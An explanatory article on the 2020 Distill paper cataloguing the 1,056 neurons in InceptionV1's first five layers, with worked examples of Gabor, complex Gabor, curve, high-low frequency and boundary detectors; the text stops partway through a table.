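# The 2020 Distill Article "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1"

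## What is the article, and how did its authors sort the neurons?

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" is a catalog of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of an image-recognition network. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter published it in April 2020 in *Distill*, an online journal about machine learning. They tried to work out what each neuron detects, and they sorted the neurons into families whose members detect similar things, such as the same curve at different angles. For some neurons, they also showed how the network builds the detector from simpler ones in the previous layer.

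The article was the second in *Distill*'s Circuits thread, a series of short papers on the inner workings of neural networks. The first, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), had come out a month earlier. It argued that researchers should study single neurons, and even single weights, much as early biologists studied cells. Most work on interpretability (the attempt to understand what neural networks compute) aimed instead at simple explanations of a whole network's behavior. The article applies *Zoom In*'s approach to a sizable part of InceptionV1. It grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in that network.

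### The network and its first five layers

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that a Google-led team built in 2014. As *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) recounts, it won that year's classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, over a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It has about 10,000 neurons.

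A neuron in such a network is a fixed pattern of numbers, called weights, that the network compares with each part of the image. For example, a neuron might cover a 3×3 patch of a grayscale image, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and have weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The network multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds up the nine products. A patch that is black except for a white right column gives 3. An evenly gray patch gives 0 because the left and right columns cancel, and a patch that is black except for a white left column gives −3. The network then applies a function called ReLU, max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum s unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The neuron's outputs for the three patches are therefore 3, 0 and 0, which makes it a crude detector of vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

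Convolution means that the network repeats this sum, with the same weights, at every position in the image, which produces a map of where such edges lie. Each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before it, so a neuron there has a separate grid of weights for each neuron it takes input from. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network classifies photographs well.

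The layer sizes come from *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network. The layer names are the ones the catalog uses.

| Layer | Neurons | Size of the weight grid | Positions in the output map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 56×56 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 56×56 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5, by branch | 28×28 |
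| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5, by branch | 28×28 |

The five layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 neurons, a total of 1,056, or about a tenth of the network. Nearly half are in the last layer, mixed3b.

Olah and his co-authors started with the early layers for two reasons. These layers are easier to study because they are close to the pixels, contain fairly few neurons and need only short chains of weights to explain. Findings about them also seemed the most likely to hold for other networks. Researchers had long known that the first layer of almost any vision network develops edge and color detectors. Olah and his colleagues had also seen detectors for curves and for changes in fineness of detail in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though they called that evidence anecdotal.

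### What counted as evidence about a neuron

The authors relied mainly on feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights that lead into and out of a neuron.

To make a feature visualization, a computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the neuron's output rises. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* writes the goal as finding the image that maximizes

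Σ h(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y),

where h(x, y) is the neuron's output at one position. Without further constraints the procedure mostly produces high-frequency static that happens to excite the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described several remedies. One is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which favors patterns that still excite the neuron after small changes.

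The method is useful because it separates what excites a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If a photograph of a dog on grass excites a neuron, either the dog or the grass could be responsible. Apart from leftover artifacts, everything in an optimized image is there because it increased the neuron's output.

But the optimized image is one extreme case, and it can mislead. Neuron 143 in the later layer mixed4a had a visualization with two eyes and some downward curves, resembling the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The photographs that excited the neuron included one of a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. The neuron responds mostly to fur texture, and the head was an artifact of looking at a single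 image.

Dataset examples are real images, or crops of them, ranked by how strongly they activate a neuron. A researcher can look at the weak activations as well as the strongest, which matters because even a selective neuron is active fairly often. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later reported in *Curve Detectors* that curve detectors fire at about 10% of positions, so a page of top-ranked images shows only a small fraction of what activates them.

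A neuron's weights provide a different kind of check on its label. The incoming weights show which earlier features the neuron is built from. If a supposed curve detector is built from shorter curve pieces laid out along an arc, that supports the label. A second, unrelated set of strong inputs would count against it. The outgoing weights show how later neurons use its output. Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors feed neurons that would naturally need curves, such as detectors of circles and spirals.

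Looking through all this for a thousand neurons takes good tools. OpenAI, where the authors worked, published a website called Microscope with a visualization of every neuron in several well-known vision networks. OpenAI said the site cut the time needed to explore neurons from minutes to seconds and helped the team discover unexpected detectors.

### Pictures as variable names

Throughout the article, a small feature visualization represents each neuron, because few readers can keep hundreds of index numbers in mind. The authors compared the picture to a variable name in a computer program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something meaningful. They did not claim that the picture captures everything the neuron does.

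The comparison comes from reverse engineering. Someone who takes apart a compiled program finds values in numbered slots and names them to follow the logic. Naming a slot "is_curve" makes the rest of the code easier to read, but the name is a hypothesis, and the value may turn out to mean something slightly different. If the mixed4a neuron above had kept its first picture as its name, every diagram that included it would have shown a dog's head instead of fur.

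### How the authors drew the circuits

In the article, a circuit is a set of neurons and the weights between them. Each diagram shows one neuron, the neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections to it, and the grids of weights that join them.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains the method at length. The weights between two layers form an array with four dimensions, which are horizontal offset, vertical offset, earlier neuron and later neuron. Fixing the two neurons leaves a flat grid, which one can print as a small picture with one color for positive weights and another for negative. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

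A neuron in mixed3b with a 5×5 window has 256 such grids, one for each neuron in mixed3a, which is far too many to print. So the authors ranked them by L2 norm, a standard measure of overall size. For an earlier neuron i and a later neuron j,

‖W(i→j)‖ = √( Σ w(x, y)² ),

where w(x, y) is the weight at offset (x, y) and the sum runs over the whole grid. Squaring removes the sign, so a strongly inhibiting neuron ranks as high as a strongly exciting one. This matters for neurons that detect the absence of something and have almost only negative weights. The norm takes no account of how often or how strongly the earlier neuron fires, though, and a large weight on a neuron that is nearly always silent does little.

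The diagrams in the text show only a few top connections. To check for cherry-picking, readers can click on any neuron and see its 50 strongest connections to the layer before and the 50 strongest to the layer after. For a neuron in mixed3b, that covers about a fifth of the incoming connections. The others are individually weak, and Voss and colleagues admitted that they did not know how much these connections matter.

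To save computation in mixed3a and mixed3b, Szegedy and colleagues placed a "bottleneck" in front of the larger filters. This is a layer of 1×1 convolutions that combines many channels into a few. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a, for instance, first combines the 192 channels of conv2d2 into 16, and its 32 neurons take only those 16 as input. Of the 736 neurons in the two layers, 448 are behind a bottleneck.

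The authors of the catalog skipped over the bottleneck by multiplying the two sets of weights together. If a(i, b) is the weight from earlier neuron i to bottleneck channel b, and c(x, y, b, j) is the weight from that channel to the later neuron j at offset (x, y), the grid in the diagram is

w(x, y) = Σ a(i, b) · c(x, y, b, j), summed over all bottleneck channels b.

This directly links two layers that people can make sense of. According to Voss and colleagues, the bottleneck channels are often polysemantic (one channel responds to several unrelated things), because so much information has to pass through so few of them.

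The multiplication is inexact because the diagrams ignore the ReLU that the network applies between the two steps. For example, suppose one bottleneck channel computes ReLU(A − B), another computes ReLU(B − A), and a later neuron adds the two. That neuron fires whenever A and B differ. Without the ReLUs, the sum would be (A − B) + (B − A) = 0, so the diagram would show no connection.

Multiplying weights across a whole layer can hide a neuron's influence. Voss and colleagues described an object-boundary detector, mixed3b number 345, that responds equally to a change from fine texture to smooth and the reverse. A neuron two layers back, conv2d2 number 89, strongly affects the detectors that feed into the boundary detector, but its influence almost vanishes in the multiplied weights because the two cases cancel. The catalog's diagrams multiply weights only across a bottleneck, which is a smaller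 jump, and it is unclear how often cancellation makes them misleading. None of the 272 bottleneck channels in the two mixed layers is among the catalog's 1,056 neurons, so it probably leaves out some of the parts of early vision that are hardest to interpret.

Each mixed layer also has a branch that begins with max-pooling, which takes the largest value in a small region, and then applies a 1×1 convolution. Each connection in this branch has a single weight, but the authors drew it repeated across the pooled region. This correctly shows where the neuron can pick up a signal, but it also makes the inputs look as if they add up, when the network uses only the largest. The authors drew the weights of 96 neurons this way.

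### Sorting by hand

After interpreting each neuron, the authors grouped the neurons into families. They had noticed that neurons often come in sets, sometimes of a dozen, that detect the same thing at different orientations or in different colors. They based the families on these sets where they existed.

The authors called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some are "real", but described many others as categories of convenience or ones they held with low confidence. The amount of work behind each label also varied widely. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues had listed seven lines of evidence, including tests on synthetic curves and a version of the circuit with weights set by hand. Many other neurons in the catalog got a few minutes of cursory inspection.

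The article justifies publishing such a classification by comparing it to Dmitri Mendeleev's work. Mendeleev is said to have found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them, a game of "chemical solitaire", though the article acknowledges that some historians doubt he used cards. Even so, sorting can be worth doing before anyone has a theory that justifies it. Biologists classified species long before evolution explained why the groups exist. The comparison is a reasonable defense of the classification as a working tool, but it isn't evidence for these particular families. Many early scientific classifications turned out to be wrong, and Mendeleev's gained acceptance later, when chemists found elements he had predicted.

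### Why not let a program do it?

An automatic method already existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each neuron with a large set of images in which people had marked colors, textures, materials, objects, parts and scenes. For each neuron, the program marks the regions where its output is in the top 0.5% of all its values. It then measures how well those regions match the regions people marked for a concept:

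IoU = (area in both) / (area in either).

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the one with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

Olah and his co-authors saw their catalog as similar in some ways to Network Dissection, but found its automatic labels unhelpful in mixed3b. Many neurons that looked to them like curve, boundary or eye detectors were weakly matched to some object, often one that such an early layer could hardly recognize. For example, Network Dissection matched neuron 372 most closely to cats, while the authors thought it detected left-oriented whiskers, based on the images that excite it.

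Both labels could arise because whiskers lie on cats. A whisker detector therefore activates inside regions that people have marked "cat", and an overlap of just over 4% is enough for the program to assign that label. The program also could not have produced the article's label, because Bau and colleagues had removed distinctions such as "left" and "top" when they merged their labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 threshold as surprisingly low and adds that an overlap score does not show whether the network uses the neuron in that role. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* at least looks for evidence of use by tracing weights.

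Network Dissection's own tests had already shown its weakness in early layers. Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether the program's labels described what neurons in AlexNet, an older network, respond to. In the highest convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The program's vocabulary had 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colors, so it was poorly suited to a layer full of edges and curves.

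Still, the program applies the same rule to every neuron and gives each label a score that others can reproduce. Sorting by eye does neither, and a different team might well have grouped the neurons into different families. The whisker neuron shows that a person can notice things a fixed vocabulary misses, but we can't infer from it how often the people were right about the other 1,055 neurons.

The closest thing to an overall figure is an estimate Olah gave in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. That would be around 845 of the neurons in the catalog, leaving some 200. The slides include no test for when a neuron counts as understood, so the number is best taken as an expert's impression of his own team's progress. The authors released the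 full taxonomy as five JSON files, one per layer, which readers can use to form their own estimates.

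## What do the neurons in the first three layers detect?

The first three layers contain 320 of the catalog's 1,056 neurons. These neurons detect small, simple patterns, partly because each one covers only a small part of the 224-by-224-pixel image. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues listed imply that each neuron covers a square 7 pixels across in conv2d0, 11 in conv2d1, and 19 in conv2d2.

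### Edges and color contrasts in conv2d0

The neurons in conv2d0 work directly on pixels. Each has a 7×7 grid of weights for red, another for green and another for blue, 147 weights in all. The network moves these grids across the image two pixels at a time (a "stride" of 2), so the output map has half the image's width and height.

Most neurons in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which detect edges or stripes, or color-contrast detectors. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in a summary of the article, gives their combined share as 85%. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, put the number of Gabor filters at 28 out of 64. Combining the two figures gives 26 or 27 color-contrast detectors and nine or ten other neurons.

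A Gabor filter is a set of parallel stripes that fades out toward the edges. Its weight at a point (x, y), measured from the center, is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The cosine produces the stripes. The angle θ sets their direction, the wavelength λ sets the width of one light-dark cycle, and the phase ψ slides the stripes sideways. The exponential makes them fade, at a rate that depends on σ, and γ controls how elongated the visible patch is.

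For example, take vertical stripes (θ = 0) with λ = 4 pixels and σ = 2 pixels. The middle row of the 7×7 grid then has these weights:

| Phase ψ | x = −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 |
| −90° | 0.32 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 90° | −0.32 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | 0.32 |

At a phase of 0°, the filter responds to a bright vertical line with darkness on both sides. At −90° it responds to an edge that is bright on the right, and at 90° to an edge that is bright on the left. The weights at 90° are the negative of those at −90°, because shifting a cosine by half a cycle reverses its sign.

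Color-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side of their receptive field and the opposite hue on the other, such as green beside purple or orange beside blue. They vary in hue and orientation. If a detector responds to green on the left and purple on the right, swapping the hues has the same effect as rotating it 180 degrees.

### Why the first layer is messy

In the other vision networks the authors had looked at, the first layer contained nearly perfect versions of these detectors. InceptionV1's are distorted, and the authors called them "messy" for lack of a better word. They guessed that the gradient had reached the early layers poorly during training. The gradient is the set of numbers that determines how training changes each weight. The computer calculates these numbers from the classification error at the end of the network, working back layer by layer, and they can shrink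 on the way. Szegedy and colleagues had worried about this when they designed the network, so they attached extra classifiers to its middle layers to strengthen the gradient.

InceptionV1 also came out before batch normalization, which keeps each neuron's values in a standard range during training and makes deep networks much easier to train. A later version of the network, from the software library TF-Slim, does use it. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed the first layer of that version because its weights were cleaner, which they thought was probably due to batch normalization. This fits the guess about gradients. But the two networks may also differ in other training settings, and *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* reports that its team had no way of knowing the cause.

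The count of 28 Gabor filters is slightly subjective, because someone had to decide how distorted a filter could be and still count as a Gabor.

### Filters in opposite pairs

The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, like the −90° and 90° filters above. Shang, Sohn and colleagues had already measured this for AlexNet in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016). They matched each filter with its nearest opposite and calculated the pair's cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact negatives and 0 for filters whose weights are orthogonal. The similarities centered clearly below zero in AlexNet's first layer but were only slightly negative for random filters. The pairing weakened in deeper layers.

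Shang and colleagues attributed the pairs to ReLU. Because ReLU discards negative sums, a single filter can register an edge with the bright side on the right or one with the bright side on the left, but not both. To register both, the network has to learn a second filter. They then built networks in which each filter produced two outputs, ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r), where r is the filter's weighted sum. This change removed the proposed need for a second filter, and the pairs disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation.

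### Complex Gabors in conv2d1

The 64 neurons in conv2d1 have 1×1 filters. Each takes a weighted sum of the conv2d0 neurons' outputs at a single position, so it can't combine edges from different positions into a shape. It can still combine several detectors into one that responds to a wider range of images.

The article sorts this layer's neurons into seven families and leaves some uncategorized. The families are Gabor, complex Gabor, low frequency, color contrast, multicolor, color and hatch. Low-frequency neurons respond to broader, more gradual changes in brightness. Hatch neurons respond to a texture of crossed lines, which looks the same after a quarter turn. This layer's color-contrast detectors tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0, and some Gabor-like neurons are less selective for a single orientation.

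Like an ordinary Gabor filter, a complex Gabor detects edges at a particular orientation, but it responds about equally whichever side is dark, and the edge's exact position matters less. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" uses the complex Gabor to show how this tolerance arises.

Consider the simple 3×3 edge filter described earlier, which gives r = 3 when the bright side is on the right and r = −3 when it is on the left. Suppose a conv2d1 neuron has a weight of 0.5 on this filter and 0.5 on its negative. (These numbers are invented.)

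| Patch | ReLU(r) | ReLU(−r) | Output of the conv2d1 neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright side on the right | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bright side on the left | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Evenly gray | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two edges give the same output. In general,

ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) = |r|,

because at least one of the two terms is always zero and the other equals the size of r. The neuron loses the sign of r, which is the information about which side is dark.

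Position is a separate problem. If a pattern of stripes slides sideways under a Gabor filter, r rises and falls like a cosine. After a quarter of a cycle, light and dark cancel and |r| is zero, even though the stripes are still there. The remedy is to add a second pair of filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle away from those of the first pair. Here are the outputs for an idealized case, again with invented numbers, in which each filter has a maximum response of 10:

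| Shift of the stripes | First pair | Second pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/8 cycle | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1/4 cycle | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3/8 cycle | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The summed output never falls below 10, while a single filter would output zero for half of every cycle. The network's real filters are messier, but "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports the same basic arrangement. Complex Gabors receive excitation from several Gabor filters at similar orientations, including filters with dark and light reversed.

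Some of the tolerance probably also comes from the network's design. A max-pooling step between conv2d0 and conv2d1 keeps only the largest output in each 3×3 block, so an edge can move a few pixels without changing the value that reaches conv2d1. After pooling, the positive and negative halves of a pair may come from slightly different places, so the formula for |r| is exact only at a single position. It would take an experiment to measure how much of a complex Gabor's tolerance comes from pooling and how much from its learned weights.

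### The parallel with the visual cortex

The name "complex Gabor" comes from neuroscience. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple" and "complex" cells in the visual cortex of cats. According to the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organization, complex cells respond to an edge at their preferred orientation regardless of its exact position.

A standard model of these cells closely resembles the calculation above. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) models a complex cell by squaring and adding the responses of two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart. For sliding stripes this gives cos² + sin² = 1, a constant response. InceptionV1 has no squaring step, so even in the ideal case its sum of absolute values varies between 10 and 14.1. The type of calculation is similar, but this doesn't show that the network and the brain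 arrive at it in the same way.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" also describes the complex Gabor as an early example of "union over cases", a pattern in which the network detects several versions of something separately and a later neuron responds to any of them. The same pattern appears much deeper in InceptionV1, where detectors for dog heads facing left and right feed into a detector for dog heads facing either way.

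Discarding the sign of an edge loses useful information, though. Shang and colleagues also tested networks whose neurons output only |r|. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, these networks misclassified 35.0% of test images, compared with 31.5% for networks that kept ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r) separate. Ordinary ReLU networks with the same number of filters misclassified 36.3%. InceptionV1's second layer keeps some information about sign, since it contains ordinary Gabor detectors alongside the complex ones.

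### Lines, curves and a tiny circle in conv2d2

The 192 neurons in conv2d2 have 3×3 filters, so they can combine different edges at different positions. The first detectors for simple shapes appear in this layer.

About a quarter of the layer's neurons (some 48) detect lines. They respond more to a single longer line than to the repeated stripes that excite a Gabor filter. In an idealized vertical line detector, the weights from vertical-edge neurons would be positive in the middle column of the 3×3 grid and negative in the columns on either side. Three short segments stacked end to end would then excite the detector, and extra stripes on either side would inhibit it.

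Other shapes need segments at different angles. Segments that turn slightly from one position to the next form a tiny curve, and two segments that meet at a sharp angle form a corner. In the feature visualizations, the curves visibly consist of short Gabor pieces.

The layer also has a few detectors for diverging lines and a single detector for a very tiny circle. Olah and colleagues showed that a small circle detector and a diverging-line detector can use the same inputs, which are line-like complex Gabors at various orientations. They differ in which orientation excites the neuron at each position around the center:

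```
 Circle        Diverging lines

 /  —  \          \  |  /
 |     |          —     —
 \  —  /          /  |  \
```

The segments of the circle are at right angles to lines drawn out from the center, while the segments of the diverging lines point along them.

All of these neurons respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape, as one would expect from neurons that add up their inputs. If each of the eight segments in the circle contributed 1, a half circle would still give about 4. A short curve that runs along part of a line detector's preferred line can also excite that detector.

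### Color and texture in conv2d2

Color center-surround neurons respond to one hue in the center of their receptive field and the opposite hue around it. In the example that Olah and colleagues traced, the network builds them from color-contrast detectors at many orientations. To detect green surrounded by purple, it combines detectors for a green-purple boundary on every side, each with the green facing inward, so the resulting neuron has no preferred orientation. Similar neurons appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

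Color also helps the network detect lines. Olah and colleagues found that color-contrast detectors excite line detectors when the color changes from one side of the line to the other, whatever the hues. A change of color along the line inhibits line detectors. A line detector's visualization may look like a plain stroke despite this color input.

Texture detectors make up another large part of the layer. Different neurons detect Gabor-like stripes, hatching, and coarse or fine textures. A handful detect different textures on the two sides of their receptive field, and this type of neuron becomes much more important in the next layer.

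### An automatic check on the first two layers

Dey and colleagues tested whether an automatic method would find the same kinds of variation that people had found by hand for the catalog. They looked for "tuning dimensions", a term from neuroscience for properties of an image, such as the angle of an edge, that account for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activity. They expected to find seven in the first two layers, based on the catalog. These were the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor patterns, and the contrasts green/purple, orange/blue, green/red and blue/red.

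The researchers ran one million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the outputs of all 64 neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They then used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions in the data that vary as independently of one another as possible, to extract 16 components. For each component, they took 32 points from its lowest observed value to its highest and optimized an image to reproduce the neurons' activity at each point. The resulting row of images let a person see what changed along the component. In conv2d0, vertical edges became steadily finer along one component, and dark-light edges turned into light-dark ones along another.

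ICA recovered all seven dimensions in both layers. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method whose components must be at right angles to each other, missed Gabor frequency and green/red contrast in conv2d0, and green/red contrast in conv2d1. Dey and colleagues had first tried both methods on an artificial set of 28 Gabor filters with known frequencies, angles and phases. ICA recovered every dimension there too, while PCA missed only the angle.

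The result on the artificial filters is stronger because the right answer was known in advance. For InceptionV1, people judged the matches by eye. Dey and colleagues warned that this invites confirmation bias, since viewers are more likely to notice changes they expect, and published the images so that readers could judge for themselves. They had also compared variants of their method by checking the results against the dimensions they expected, which makes the agreement less independent than it looks. With 16 components to search for seven expected properties, a match could also have occurred by chance.

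Even a perfect match would show only that edges and color contrasts account for much of what varies in these layers, not that each neuron is in the right family. Dey and colleagues stopped at conv2d1. Interpreting one dimension took a person about two minutes, and the later layers have at least 192 neurons each, with no short list of dimensions to check the results against.

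## What do the neurons in the next two layers detect?

The fourth and fifth layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, contain most of the catalog's neurons and a much wider variety of families than the first three. Their neurons also cover more of the image. The layer sizes imply that the largest filters cover a square 59 pixels across in mixed3a and 91 pixels across, or about 40% of the image's width, in mixed3b. That is large enough to contain an eye, the edge of an object or even a very small head.

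### Detecting the absence of color

The color-contrast neurons in the first three layers compare one hue with another. Mixed3a has the first neurons that compare color with no color. The simplest of these are the black-and-white detectors.

The article shows the circuit for one of these neurons. Almost all of its large weights are negative, and they come from neurons that detect colors. The article describes the result as roughly NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR ...), meaning the neuron fires only where none of the color neurons do.

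A weighted sum can do this with the help of a bias, a constant that the network adds before it applies ReLU. The color neurons' own outputs are never negative, so negative weights alone could only give zero or less, and the neuron would never fire. Suppose the bias is 2 and three color neurons each have a weight of −1 (all the numbers here are invented):

output = ReLU(2 − red − green − blue).

| Patch | Red | Green | Blue | Sum | Output |
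|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pale pink | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bright red | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Red and green stripes | 3 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

One strong color is enough to turn the neuron off, and a second makes no further difference. The pale pink patch shows that the formula is only approximate, because the neuron's output falls gradually, whereas a true NOT would give only yes or no. Dynamically Typed described this as more color in the input making black and white less likely. A neuron with exactly these weights would also respond as strongly to a blank gray wall as to an old photograph, because no term in the sum increases with detail.

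"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" suggests that detecting black-and-white photographs could help with classification if some ImageNet classes contain more of them than others, and it points to a neuron that detects black-and-white portraits. Olah and colleagues traced another use of this information, in which the network builds detectors for color on one side and black and white on the other, facing in different directions. It then arranges these detectors around a point to detect a gray center surrounded by color, or the reverse.

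### Small circles, eyes and triangles

Mixed3a also has detectors for small circles and eyes. The network builds them from early curve detectors and a single primitive circle detector in conv2d2. Each curve detector contributes at the part of the rim where a circle would bend in its direction. For example, a detector for arcs like the top of an "o" contributes at the top of the circle. The primitive circle detector, which responds to tiny round shapes, also contributes.

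The previous layer, conv2d2, does much the same with smaller parts, combining short edges arranged around a center into a tiny circle. Eye detectors may be wired the same way because an eye that fits in such a small window is little more than a round spot.

Triangle detectors combine conv2d2's line detectors with "shifted line" detectors, which respond to a line off to one side of their receptive field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side of the triangle adds 4 to the sum and the bias is −6. A complete triangle gives 12 − 6 = 6. Two sides that meet at a corner give 8 − 6 = 2, and a single line gives 4 − 6 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron responds most strongly to a triangle, but it also responds to any corner. Photographs contain far more corners than triangles, so most of the activations of a neuron like this would come from corners, even though it is labeled a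 triangle detector.

The outgoing weights suggest that the network uses the real neurons in this looser way, which feature visualization alone would not have shown. The article reports that later layers often seem to treat triangle detectors, and other neurons for angles, as detectors of several edges at once. Later neurons also combine these detectors with many other inputs to detect convex boundaries, where the outline of an object bulges outward.

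### A change in fineness of detail

A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and smooth texture on the other. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, or how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Feathers have a high spatial frequency, and an out-of-focus lawn has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the Circuits thread, identifies fifteen of these neurons in mixed3a, each oriented differently. The researchers hadn't expected to find them in a vision network.

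These detectors can help find the edges of objects. A camera focused on a hummingbird shows the small feathers on its head and blurs the background, so the fineness of detail changes sharply at the bird's outline, even where the bird and the background have the same color and brightness. The image crops that most strongly activated one of the detectors included the head of a hummingbird, the metal lattice of a microphone and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick.

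A change in detail is an imperfect cue for an object's boundary, so a high-low frequency detector is not yet a boundary detector. The same neuron fired within a single object, at the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark laid over a picture.

The circuit uses two groups of conv2d2 neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. If H and L are the outputs of the two groups, a detector for fine detail on the left computes something like

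output = ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left).

With invented values, this gives:

| Patch | H_left | H_right | L_left | L_right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers on the left, blur on the right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Feathers everywhere | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur everywhere | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur on the left, feathers on the right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes to −6 before ReLU, so the network needs a separate neuron for that case. All the high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups and differ only in how the arrangement of their weights is rotated.

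The network seems to make little use of the contrast that neuron 181 in conv2d2 already detects. This is one of the layer's texture-contrast neurons, which respond to different textures on their two sides and so seemed a likely starting point. When *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examined the connection from neuron 181, the connection's weights fitted the pattern of a plain fine-texture neuron.

Mice may use a related cue. The Bernstein Network describes newly discovered visual neurons whose receptive field has two parts, tuned to different spatial frequencies. *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, from Neuroscience News, connects the discovery, made in mice, to the way brains separate objects from their backgrounds. The mouse neurons only loosely resemble those in InceptionV1, because one part of their receptive field responds to texture and the other responds only to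 patterns in a precise arrangement.

### Object boundaries in mixed3b

At first glance, mixed3b's boundary detectors look like another round of edge or curve detectors. Their weights show that they combine several kinds of evidence that one object has ended and another has begun. Number 345, for instance, detects vertical boundaries, and its inputs include:

- edge detectors, which respond to a change in brightness
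- color-contrast detectors
- high-low frequency detectors
- detectors for the ends of lines

Line ends help detect boundaries because lines that stop at the same border often continue behind an object. Each boundary cue fails in some photographs. A shadow makes an edge where there is no boundary, and a green frog on a leaf has a boundary with hardly any color contrast. A neuron that adds up several cues can still fire when one is missing.

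Most boundary detectors, including number 345, respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail. Number 345 does this because it has positive weights, arranged in a vertical line, from both neurons that detect fine detail on the left and neurons that detect it on the right. This is another example of "union over cases". It makes sense for detecting boundaries because an object's outline is in the same place whether the object is more or less detailed, or lighter or darker, than its background.

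Neuron 314 in mixed3b, which detects a double boundary, also uses negative weights. High-low frequency detectors inhibit it at positions and angles where the object should continue unbroken, because a change in detail there is evidence against that shape.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" calls boundary detectors the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. The word is shorthand for the argument that training adjusts weights only to reduce classification errors, so it should keep an early neuron only if later neurons use its output. Explaining why mixed3a contains such an odd detector therefore requires looking at what mixed3b does with it.

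*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives a rough measure of that use. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the largest weights from the high-low frequency family, eight help detect boundaries. The family also contributes to detectors for bumps, divots, lines, curves and an hourglass shape. So boundary detection looks like the main use, though not the only one. We can't tell from the weights of a finished network which use came first during training, and the argument about a "goal" depends partly on that order.

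### From an edge to a circle

Curve detection best shows how the layers work together, because InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds the ten in mixed3b. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters form "proto-lines", proto-lines form lines and early curves, and these together form the full curve detectors.

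Clocks are among the images that most excite one of these ten neurons, so the rim of a clock is a good example to follow. The widths in the table are the largest possible for each layer.

| Layer | Width covered, in pixels | What can respond to part of the rim |
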